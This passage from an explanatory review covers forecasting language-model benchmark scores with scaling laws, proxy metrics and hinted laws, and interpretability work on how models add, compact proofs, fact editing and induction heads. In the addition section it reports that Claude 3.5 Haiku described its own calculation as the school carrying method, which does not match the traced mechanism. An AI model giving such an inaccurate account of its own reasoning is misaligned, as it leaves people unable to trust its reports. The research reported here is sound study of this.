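where C is training compute and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Q is accuracy on a scale where guessing counts as zero:

Q = (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance).

Suppose a model scores 62.5% on questions with four options. Chance is 25%, so Q is 0.5 and −log Q is 0.69. If α is 0.2, ten times as much compute multiplies −log Q by 10^(−0.2), or 0.63. Q is then 0.65 and accuracy is 73%. Another tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy to 82%.

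Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison on their own runs, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 for a two-step method that fits a straight line from loss to accuracy and 4.7 for one that fits a sigmoid. They attribute the difference to errors that compound from one step to the next.

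Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy in a single step from model size and data, their average error was more than 30 points. The length of the extrapolation may explain much of this, because their targets used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model. At that range, a small error in the shape of the curve becomes a very large error in the prediction. The comparison by Krajewski and colleagues is good evidence for the direct law over short extrapolations, but it doesn't establish which method is better over long ones.

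The direct law holds for one mixture of training text. Models that Krajewski and colleagues trained only on C4 stayed at chance on code and mathematics. All the models in the study were standard transformers with no later tuning. The fit left out runs less than 5 points above chance, and extrapolation became reliable only above an amount of compute that differed between benchmarks.

These results are compatible with the 39% because Krajewski and colleagues held the recipe and the tests fixed, while Lourie and colleagues also asked what happens when those change. Regular trends on 12 popular benchmarks are also not evidence that most of the 46 would become regular under one recipe, so a developer has to check each benchmark separately.

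### Measuring how well a model follows an expert

A weak model may fail to solve a problem but still assign a high probability to a good next step. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use this in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* to get information from models that score near chance. They give a model a worked solution by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and record the probabilities it assigns at each token. From these they calculate ten measures, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's five most probable. Each measure has eight versions, making 80 "proxy metrics". The versions weight tokens differently, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens or to those where the model is uncertain.

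In one test, Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 training steps of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model to predict its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. Over ten benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss on web text and 5.5 with compute. Errors varied widely between benchmarks. On HellaSwag, the error was 0.3 points with proxy metrics and 9.4 with loss, while on OpenBookQA it was 6.9 with proxy metrics and almost zero with compute. Proxy metrics were the most accurate of the three on only five benchmarks, so their main advantage is that they avoided very large errors.

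This forecast covers one model over one training run. Patel and colleagues leave open whether the same curves hold across models of different sizes, as they must for a forecast from a ladder of smaller models.

They used small models to choose training text for larger ones, ranking 25 text collections by how well a model with one billion parameters would score after training on each. With models of 4 million parameters, which took about 1/100,000 of the larger model's compute, the best of 80 proxies on this test put more than 85% of the pairs of collections in the right order. Benchmark scores needed about 10,000 times as much compute to do as well. No single proxy was best everywhere, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

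### Hinted scaling laws

On a hard benchmark, every model in a ladder may score close to zero. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) address this in *Hinted Scaling Laws* by giving each model some help with the same questions. They set the amount of help with a hint level H and study how accuracy depends on both H and scale. At H = 0 the model takes the original test.

They tested three kinds of hint:

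- Truncation puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3 the model sees the first 30%.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden at random. At H = 0.3 the model sees 30% of the words.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence every token. The software adds H times the teacher's logits to the model's own and samples from the result.

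For truncation and masking, they removed the final answer from the solution so that the model could not simply copy it.

As an example of logit mixing, suppose a model gives the wrong token a logit 2 higher than the right one, while the teacher gives the right token a logit 4 higher than the wrong one. If these are the only two candidates and the temperature is 1, the model picks the right token 12% of the time without help. The probability rises to 50% at H = 0.5 and 88% at H = 1.

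The joint law for scale and help is

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁c + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here c is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, or of the number of parameters for families with no published compute. A is the highest accuracy the curve can reach and B is its lower end. F is a floor, which keeps accuracy flat until the curve rises above it. Help can substitute for scale in this law, since one unit of H has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(β₂/β₁).

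An invented example shows how this makes a forecast possible. Let F and B be 0, A be 1, β₁ be 2 and β₂ be 6, and choose β₃ so that the total inside σ is −7 for a model with 10²⁰ FLOPs and no hint. The law then gives:

| Training compute | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 0.01% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 10²⁰ FLOPs | 0.09% | 1.8% | 27% |
| 10²³ FLOPs | 27% | 88% | 99% |

A researcher can estimate both slopes from the small models' scores with hints. Without hints, each model would probably fail all 256 problems, leaving nothing to extrapolate. At H = 1, ten times the compute raises the score from 4.7% to 27%, an increase of 2 inside σ. For the 10²⁰ model, half a unit more help raises the score from 1.8% to 27%, an increase of 3. Removing the whole hint therefore subtracts 6, and a thousand times as much compute adds 6 back, so the forecast for the largest model without a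 hint is 27%.

The main test used Delphi, an open series of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOPs. On GSM8K, every model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%, and the largest model scored 25.9%. The teacher for logit mixing was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the full solution in its prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the joint law to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, and it forecast the largest model's score to within 3 points.

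The alternative was a standard law, a sigmoid fitted only to the scores without hints. The fit that van Adrichem and colleagues report in their abstract used models with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs and forecast 13 points too low. Adding models up to 10²² FLOPs still left it 12 points too low. They report a different fit in the caption of their opening figure, which forecast too high. It used only the three smallest models, which had at least 5,600 times less compute than the largest.

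When a sigmoid is fitted to scores near zero, a few lucky answers can greatly raise or lower its forecast. Suppose two models trained with 10¹⁹ and 10¹⁹·⁵ FLOPs score 0.5% and 1.0%. A sigmoid from 0 to 100% through those points predicts 57% at 10²³ FLOPs. If the scores are 1.0% and 1.2% instead, it predicts 4%.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested families of publicly released models, such as Qwen and Gemma, on problems from AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Across all of these and Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points for hinted laws and 21 for the standard law. The average of the truncation and masking forecasts beat the standard law in 17 of the 19 comparisons in the main text. These comparisons include only cases where some but not all models in the family scored zero without hints, which is where a standard law performs worst.

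Much of the accuracy on Delphi came from averaging. Over long distances, masking alone forecast far too low and truncation far too high, and these errors may not cancel on another benchmark. Logit mixing was steadier, but it needed repeated training runs. Its average error over nine fits was 3.3 points with several random seeds at nearly every amount of compute, but 10.2 points with the ladder's original models, most of which were trained from one seed.

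A useful hint must help stronger models more than weaker ones, or at least sooner. To show this, van Adrichem and colleagues tried a method that, with probability H, replaces the model's answer with the correct one. Every model that scores zero by itself scores 50% at H = 0.5, so the new scores don't show which model is closer to solving the problem. Forecasts from this method were very poor.

They also tried the two-step method on Delphi. When fitted only to small models, it predicted scores near zero for the largest model, because the small models' accuracy showed no rise for the second step to fit. Adding stronger models from outside the ladder made it possible to fit the sigmoid. But the largest Delphi model was on the steep part of the curve, so small errors in the predicted loss produced large errors in accuracy, as in the middle row of the earlier table.

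Hints require a correct solution to every problem, and logit mixing also needs a stronger teacher that uses the same tokens. GSM8K comes with solutions, but van Adrichem and colleagues had much stronger models write them for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. One use they propose for the method is to anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities, but people would have to write the solutions for a skill that no existing model has. Delphi was the only true ladder in the study. Models in the other families may differ in more than size, so it is hard to tell whether errors there come from the method or the models.

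### How to judge a forecast

A forecast should be tested on larger models that played no part in the fit, because a close fit to small models is weak evidence that the forecast will hold for larger ones. In Patel and colleagues' HellaSwag test, all three curves fitted the early checkpoints well, with R² above 0.9, but one still missed the final score by 9.4 points. How far a forecast extrapolates matters as much as its error. Krajewski and colleagues' error of 2.0 points came from extrapolating by a factor of at most 6.7 in compute, and van Adrichem and colleagues' error of 3 points from a factor of 1,000, so the two errors can't be used to rank the methods.

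Errors in percentage points are easier to compare than relative errors. Krajewski and colleagues' forecasts missed by 1.5 points on LBPP, a coding test with low scores, and by 1.9 points on ARC-Easy. As shares of the true scores, these errors are 13% and 2.4%, which makes the smaller miss look much worse. A developer also has to compare the error with the difference between the options. Forecasts that are typically off by 4 points can't show which of two recipes is better when their scores differ by 2 points, unless both forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

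A forecast should also beat a simple baseline, and a fitted curve may be a poor baseline. For the largest Qwen2.5 model on AIME, the standard law fitted to two small models predicted almost 100%. The true score was 12%, so the law missed by 88 points, while a guess of zero would have missed by 12. The hinted forecast missed by 3.0 points. The fair comparison is with the guess of zero, which the hinted forecast still clearly beats.

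Finally, researchers should commit to a forecast before they know the result. Van Adrichem and colleagues kept the large models out of each fit, but they chose the form of their law after looking at curves that included those models. Bhagia and colleagues reasonably left BoolQ and WinoGrande out of their main results because the measurements were noisy, but a developer shouldn't drop a benchmark after seeing that the forecast failed. Before the large model finishes training, the developer should record the formula, the ladder models, the rule for excluding noisy benchmarks, and the exact version of the test and its prompts. The record should also give the forecast as a range, such as 20% to 30%, because "about 25%" doesn't specify which scores would count as a failure.

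## Whether components predict a model's answers

A forecast from smaller models can be accurate even if nobody knows how the large model works out its answers. Someone who does know should be able to predict more, such as which questions the model will get wrong and what it will answer instead. Addition is a good test case because problems are easy to generate and check, and researchers have proposed three accounts of how language models add.

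### Three accounts of addition

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, forms the answer in the MLP layers of the second half of the network. About 200 units in each of these layers (1.5%) are enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. One unit was active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Other units respond when one of the numbers in the problem is even or falls within a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important units to at least one such rule.

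Several rules combine to produce the answer. Suppose that, for 36 + 59, one group of units adds 2 to the logit of every number from 90 to 99, another adds 3 to every number ending in 5, and a third adds 1 to every odd number. Then 95 gets 6, 85 gets 4 and 93 gets 3, so the model answers 95.

In the second account, the model uses a more unified method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent numbers up to 99. The activity at a number's position was close to a combination of a straight line and four circles, on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. They call this a helix. To check that GPT-J uses it, they replaced the real activity for one of the numbers with the fitted helix. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the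 real activity and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms.

With such a code, a model can add by rotating, as if on a clock. On the circle with a period of 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180 degrees, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle with a period of 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum of 342 degrees corresponds to 95. In GPT-J, MLP layers 14 to 18 seem to build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two angles.

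The third account is from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59, and finds two parallel paths. One estimates the sum roughly, with features for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" that lead to a sum near 92. The other looks up the last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which does not match the graph.

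### What the accounts predict about errors

| Account | Why the model answers 95 | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | More support for 95 than for any other number | Numbers that satisfy many of the same rules |
| Rotating codes | The angles for 36 and 59 add up to those for 95 | Off by ten or a multiple of ten |
| Parallel paths | 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate | Off by ten |

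The rotating codes make errors of ten likely because 85, 95 and 105 have the same position on the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Only the slowest circle and the straight line separate them. An answer of 94 would conflict with all four circles. The parallel paths also make errors of ten likely, because if the rough estimate were 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85.

GPT-J got 19.5% of the 10,000 two-digit addition problems wrong. Of its wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. A model that used the school method and forgot to carry would also give answers that were ten too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign of this pattern. With over 400 answers that were ten too low, a strong tendency would probably have shown up.

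They suggest instead that the errors arise in the last stage, where units raise the logits of numbers spaced ten apart. The final logits also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why the model is more often ten too low than ten too high. This explanation fits the errors, but they came up with it after seeing them. We also can't use the errors to choose between the three accounts, because a bag of heuristics can produce errors of ten too. In the example with three groups of units, removing the group for numbers from 90 to 99 leaves 95 tied with 85.

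Interventions provide stricter tests. For each type of rule, Nikankin and colleagues switched off the units that follow it, then tested the model on 100 problems to which the rule applied and 100 to which it did not. The model had solved nearly all of these problems with the units on. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points on the problems covered by the rule, and by less on the others. In a second test, they chose which units to switch off using only a problem's numbers and its correct answer. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of units whose rules did not apply.

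Their account explained the model's natural errors less well. They compared 50 problems the model had solved with 50 it had not, expecting fewer rules to apply to the failures. Instead, the failures had more matching units on average, though these units together gave slightly less support to the right answer. Counting the rules that apply to a problem would therefore not have predicted failure.

Lindsey and colleagues made a more specific prediction about a task that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model had to supply the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year is 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When they replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, with the last digit expected from 9 + 9 =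 18. An intervention that only disrupted the model would have been unlikely to produce that year. However, this is a selected success, and they estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### How far the accounts are compatible

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe what the units do. A unit that supports every number ending in 5 follows a heuristic and also reads a position on the circle with a period of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of the most important units in GPT-J varies with the same periods as the helix. Nikankin and colleagues, who also tested GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, accept that periodic features matter but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism. The last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku would fit either description.

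The accounts differ on whether the model first forms a single code for the sum. In the rotating account, it does, and the later layers of GPT-J all use that code. In the bag-of-heuristics account, units can support an answer independently. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher could run the model on 36 + 59 and, just before layer 19, replace the code for 95 with the code for 72. If the later layers depend only on that code, the model should answer 72. If many units still respond directly to 36 and 59, the answer should be mixed or stay at 95.

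Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly replaced activity at the last position with a fitted helix for the correct sum. The replacement preserved much of the effect in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B but less in Llama3.1-8B, which they think may use additional methods. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that the same Llama model has a general-purpose addition module that works on circular codes, and introduces it with the problem of finding the month six months after August. Circular codes therefore seem to matter in Llama too, even if other units contribute to ordinary sums.

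A single account may also not cover every model. GPT-J and the Llama models treat a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma-2-9B splits it into digits and needs some way to combine them. In all of these experiments, the model also had to answer immediately, whereas a model that writes out its working can add one column at a time.

### The same sum in digits and in words

Researchers can test whether a model uses the same units when a problem is written in a different format, even if they don't know the model's algorithm. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues did this in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (September 2026), using 13 base models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They used 2,000 addition and subtraction problems with two or three terms, each of two or three digits, and wrote every problem in digits and in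 English, Spanish and Italian words. The prompt included one worked example in the same format.

To find the units behind an answer, the researchers paired each problem with a version that had the signs reversed, such as 44 + 22 with 44 − 22. They recorded the model's own answer to each, right or wrong, and measured how strongly it preferred the first answer to the second. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP unit at the end of the prompt contributed to this preference. If they had used the correct answers instead, the method would have found the units that could have produced the right result, which may not be the ones the model used.

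The "numeric circuit" is the 1% of units with the highest average scores on problems written in digits. De Varda and colleagues found the top 1% for each verbal format in the same way and measured the overlap by dividing the number of shared units by the number of units in either set.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
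| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 between two sets of equal size means they share about a quarter of their units. The share is about 14% for Spanish and 13% for Italian. Two random sets would share 1%, and even sets found from two samples of problems written in digits would probably not share 100%.

Across the 13 models, those with more overlap did better on the verbal problems, with a correlation between overlap and accuracy of 0.75 in English and 0.58 in Spanish. The correlation of 0.47 in Italian was not statistically significant. With so few models, these figures are imprecise, and the usual 95% interval for the English correlation runs from 0.34 to 0.92. The models are not fully independent, since four are versions of Qwen-3 and three are Llama models. A simple correlation can't separate the effect of overlap from the effects of model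 size or training.

Predicting which problems a single model will solve avoids that difficulty. For each verbal problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the units in the numeric circuit and called the total the problem's loading. Solved problems had significantly higher loadings than unsolved ones in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlations between loading and success were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29, respectively.

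Accuracy was close to zero at low loadings. It rose at higher loadings, but individual results became harder to predict. For example, if models solve 2% of problems with low loadings and 50% of those with high loadings, predicting failure is right 98% of the time for the first group, but any prediction is right only half the time for the second. Not using the numeric circuit is therefore a better sign of failure than using it is of success. This is partly because the models' accuracy is low. For the median model in Italian, someone who always predicted failure would be right 93% of the time without examining the model's components.

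The result does not depend on the approximation in attribution patching. De Varda and colleagues also ran the model on the reversed problem and replaced the numeric circuit's activity with its activity on the original problem. The model was more likely to have solved the problem when this restored more of its preference for its original answer. The relation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much stronger than for random units. This is good evidence that the circuit affects the answer. To show that the circuit makes the answer correct, researchers would need to activate it on problems the model gets wrong and check whether the model starts to solve them.

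In two further tests on Llama-3.1-8B, whether the model had solved the problems used to find the circuit mattered more than their format. A circuit found only from wrongly answered problems written in digits did not predict success on problems written in words. But when the model had solved 80% of the problems used in each format, a circuit found from any one format predicted success in all the others.

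### Is looking inside worth it?

De Varda and colleagues compared loading on Llama-3.1-8B with a much simpler measure, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Entropy predicted success about as well as loading in English, where it accounted for 11.9% of the variation and loading for 11.0%. It predicted success better in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). Entropy is also a more practical first check for a user who only wants to know which answers to distrust, since it takes one ordinary run of the model. Adding loading to entropy still improved the prediction in all three languages, so loading contains some information that entropy doesn't.

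Loading also matched or beat two probes trained to predict the model's success from its internal activity. The probes were trained on 2,000 labelled problems written in digits, while loading needs no labels. But the probes were tested on formats that were not in their training data, and probes trained on verbal problems might do better.

De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not identify the algorithm. Shared units could implement rotating codes, heuristics or parts of both, and some may not calculate the answer at all. The paired problems contain the same numbers and differ only in their signs, so a unit that only detects "plus" or "minus" could also get a high score. Some of the overlap between formats might therefore come from recognising the operation. Pairs that keep the sign and change one of the numbers would help to distinguish recognising the operation from calculating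 the answer.

### Circuit stability and difficulty probes

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) makes predictions about types of problem rather than single problems. If a model has learned a general method of addition, the same connections should matter for short and long numbers. Sun tested gemma-2-2b on 64 types of addition problem, with one to eight digits in each number. For each type, Sun ranked more than 79,000 connections by their measured importance, then calculated the correlation between the rankings for different types.

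The types fell into about five groups, and problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number. Since a + b equals b + a, a model with a general method should treat the two alike. Gemma's accuracy differed by more than 20% between some of these mirror-image types, and was usually higher when the first number was longer. But the number of groups depends on the similarity cutoff. There was only one group at a correlation of 0.4, and many more above 0.6.

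Sun also tested phi-1.5 on logical expressions. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not", "True" and "False" doesn't change its value, yet the model used different circuits with and without brackets, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the value, so a good model should respond to them differently. Greater stability therefore isn't always better, and a researcher has to decide in advance which types of input should share a circuit, because otherwise both stability and instability could count as a success for the theory.

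In two larger models, chain-of-thought prompting raised stability and accuracy on questions about sports. This is consistent with Sun's theory but doesn't establish that stability caused the improvement in accuracy. Sun split those questions at random, so the stability measure partly reflects how much circuits vary from one sample to the next.

Other researchers try to read an item's difficulty from the model's internal activity. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on the activity of 60 models, recorded before the models had written any answer. On problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty ratings based on people's results. On GSM8K, where the ratings were based on other language models' results, the best correlation was 0.58.

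They conclude that models represent how difficult a problem is for humans better than how difficult it is for language models. But the two ratings cover different sets of problems. One set, GSM8K, contains only grade-school problems, which are harder to rank because they span a narrower range of difficulty. Rating the same problems in both ways would be a fairer test.

It is also unclear how much a difficulty probe reveals about a model's own ability. The AMC correlation was 0.84 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.88 in one with 70 billion. A small model's activations may indicate that a problem comes from a hard part of the competition even if the model can't solve the easy problems. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty have little relation to how difficult problems are for models. De Varda and colleagues' probes target the model's own success, which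 is more useful for prediction.

Lugoloobi and Russell also pushed the activity of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in the "easy" direction, which improved its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, shortened its answers and made it write more code. In their example, the unmodified model had repeated a single word until it ran out of space. The intervention may therefore have helped by preventing such loops rather than by changing the model's representation of the problem's difficulty. Comparing it with a push of the same size in a random direction would help test this.

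### Compact proofs

All these methods yield statistical predictions, which can fail on the next input. Gross and colleagues (2024) asked whether knowing a model's mechanism can yield a guarantee. They trained very small transformers, with one attention layer and no MLP, to output the largest of several numbers. The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. With four numbers per input and 64 possible values for each, that takes about 16.8 million runs.

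A compact proof uses the mechanism to avoid most of this work. These models attend mainly to the largest number and copy it to the output. The proof first uses the weights to calculate the minimum attention that the larger of two numbers receives. It then calculates how strongly the copying step supports a number with that much attention, even if all other contributions favour a wrong answer. If the right answer must still get the highest score, the proof covers every input of that kind. It counts all other inputs as errors, so the result is a lower bound on accuracy.

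In a simplified case, a model receives two numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 4,096 possible inputs. If a calculation from the weights guarantees a correct answer whenever the numbers are equal or differ by at least 2, only the 126 inputs in which they differ by 1 remain. The model's accuracy is then at least 96.9%, and may be 100%. A cruder and shorter calculation might guarantee correct answers only when the numbers are equal or differ by at least 5, which would lower the bound to 88%.

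Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs on models trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. A proof can test an explanation more strictly than a faithfulness score because it must cover the worst case as well as the average.

Having to allow for the worst case is the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 logits, and the explanation leaves out 100 small effects that can each change this lead by up to 0.1. If the effects are random, they will mostly cancel out and change the lead by about 1. But a proof that doesn't account for their pattern has to allow for all of them reducing the lead, by a total of 10, so it can't guarantee the answer. Every additional layer adds more of these effects and can amplify earlier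 ones.

MLPs add a further difficulty because their units respond non-linearly. Yip and colleagues (2024) made progress on small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. They showed that the MLP approximates an integral. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025) extended compact proofs to small networks trained on more abstract mathematical operations. They guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained.

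These networks are much simpler than a language model that adds. Researchers have not isolated how GPT-J combines two angles, so they can't yet include that step in a proof. A proof would also save little work for two-digit addition, since Kantamneni and Tegmark could run all 10,000 problems. It would be more useful for longer numbers, where there are too many problems to test. For most other tasks, such as summarising an article, there is no formula for the correct answer that a proof could use.

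### Locating a fact and editing it

Knowledge of components should also help people change a model's answers permanently. The best-known evidence against this comes from Hase and colleagues' work on facts in a GPT model. Meng and colleagues (2022) had located such facts in the middle MLP layers with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to a subject such as "France", restored the normal activity in one part of the network at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. They also developed a method that changes a fact by editing the weights of one of these layers.

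Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing results can be used to choose which layer to edit. They edited facts at different layers of GPT-J and found almost no relation between the success of an edit and the tracing result for the same fact and layer. Edits often worked well in layers where the traced effect was small. The choice of layer explained most of the variation in success, and the tracing result for the particular fact explained almost nothing more.

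One reply is that tracing finds places where restoring activity brings an answer back, while an edit can work anywhere that new weights can produce a different answer, and there may be many such places. If information about France passes through layers 5, 6 and 7, an edit at layer 3 can change what all of them receive, and the original fact may still be stored where tracing found it. On this view, Hase and colleagues' result counts against using tracing to choose a layer to edit, but not necessarily against using it as evidence about where facts are stored.

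Another reply is that the first test of an edit is too easy, because an edited model may give the new answer to one question and the old answer when someone rephrases it. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of choosing which components to edit. Edits to the components that look up a fact held up better when the format of the question changed, and made the old fact harder to recover by retraining. Choosing components mainly by their effect on the output worked less well. The choice of components may therefore affect whether an edit lasts, even if it has little effect on whether the edit works at first.

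A successful edit to a component is still weak evidence that the component normally produces the behaviour being edited. Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch (2025) examined attention heads that earlier work had linked to truthful answers. They found that optimised edits to randomly chosen heads could work as well as adjusting the whole model. A flexible enough edit can apparently create a new mechanism for producing the desired answer instead of changing the existing one.

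The arithmetic experiments avoid some of this problem because they substitute activity that the model already produces, without optimising it to give a chosen answer. But they change the activity for only one run, so they can't show that a permanent edit would succeed. Researchers could run a stricter test by editing the weights behind the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature so that it supports answers ending in 4. If the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is right, 36 + 59 should then give 94 and the *Polymer* citation should give 1994, while 36 + 58 should still give 94.

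## Components followed across training and model size

The experiments on addition and editing looked for the components that produce an answer in fully trained models. To apply such a finding elsewhere, researchers need to know whether the same components have the same function earlier in training, in a larger model, or in a model from another developer. In-context learning is the best case for studying this because researchers have measured it at all four levels. They have recorded accuracy on tasks with worked examples in the prompt, better prediction of phrases that occurred earlier in a text, the attention heads responsible, and a sudden change early in training across models of many sizes.

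### Completing a repeated pattern

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A again. An induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. It depends on another head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give an example from the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name "Dursleys" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When the name comes up again and the model has read as far as "urs", the two heads work like this:

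1. At the first "leys", the previous-token head has already attended one position back and added the information that the preceding token was "urs".
2. At the second "urs", the induction head computes a query that matches positions whose preceding token was "urs".
3. The key at the first "leys" contains this information, so the induction head attends there.
4. The head copies the identity of that token to the current position, which raises the logit of "leys".

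The procedure works for any A and B, so researchers can test for it by repeating a sequence of random tokens. They look for heads that attend to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence and raise that token's logit. One-layer transformers normally have no such heads, because they have no earlier layer to carry out the first step. Induction heads can also be built in other ways. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a version that finds the earlier A, retrieves its position and moves one step forward.

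Real heads also attend to positions that are not exact matches. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can blend counts from exact matches with broader statistics of the text, in proportions that depend on the scale of the attention weights. Suppose A has occurred three times, followed twice by B and once by C, and the text has seven other positions. If a match adds 6 to a position's attention score, the head gives 66% of its attention to the Bs, 33% to the C and under 1% to everything else, which nearly matches how often B and C followed A. If a match adds only 2, the shares are 51%, 25% and 24%.

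### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models without MLPs to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. Reversing the sign so that higher is better, their measure of in-context learning was

loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token,

averaged over many texts. The score was below 0.15 nats until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the right token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as it does early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

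Individual predictions also changed. The model got better at predicting "leys" in a repeated "Dursleys", but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The new error is better evidence of what changed in the model, since few improvements would make it worse at a new name, while almost any could help with a repeated one.

Even so, changes that happen together may have a common cause. Models may learn at this point to combine the work of several layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at once. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key:

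new key at position j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1),

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. The blended key does the job of the previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

Ablation provided the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing these heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but the size of the reduction was harder to interpret because heads and MLPs can produce an effect together. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their large models and had at most 15 snapshots of each one's training. They therefore rated the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only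 models, but medium and correlational for large ones.

Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model met the definition of an induction head but did more than copy. One attended to the matching words in earlier translations of a sentence. Another worked on lists in which each line's label depended on its type, for example 0 for a month and an animal, or 3 for a colour and a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the correct type. These examples make it plausible that induction heads support more abstract learning in large models, but they are a few selected cases.

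### Two measures of in-context learning

After the sudden change, the score was nearly the same in a two-layer model as in the one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict every token better, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens, and the score removes it by subtracting the loss at one position from the loss at another. For example, if a small model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 nats between the two positions and a large model's falls from 2.2 to 1.8, both score 0.4. The large model may still be far better at learning a task from examples, which is what most people mean by in-context learning.

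Olsson and colleagues knew about both meanings of "in-context learning" and chose the loss measure because it does not depend on a choice of tasks. Later work often treated the two as interchangeable. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) distinguished the two. They called the older measure "token-loss difference" and used "in-context learning" only for few-shot accuracy, which is accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt. They tested 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

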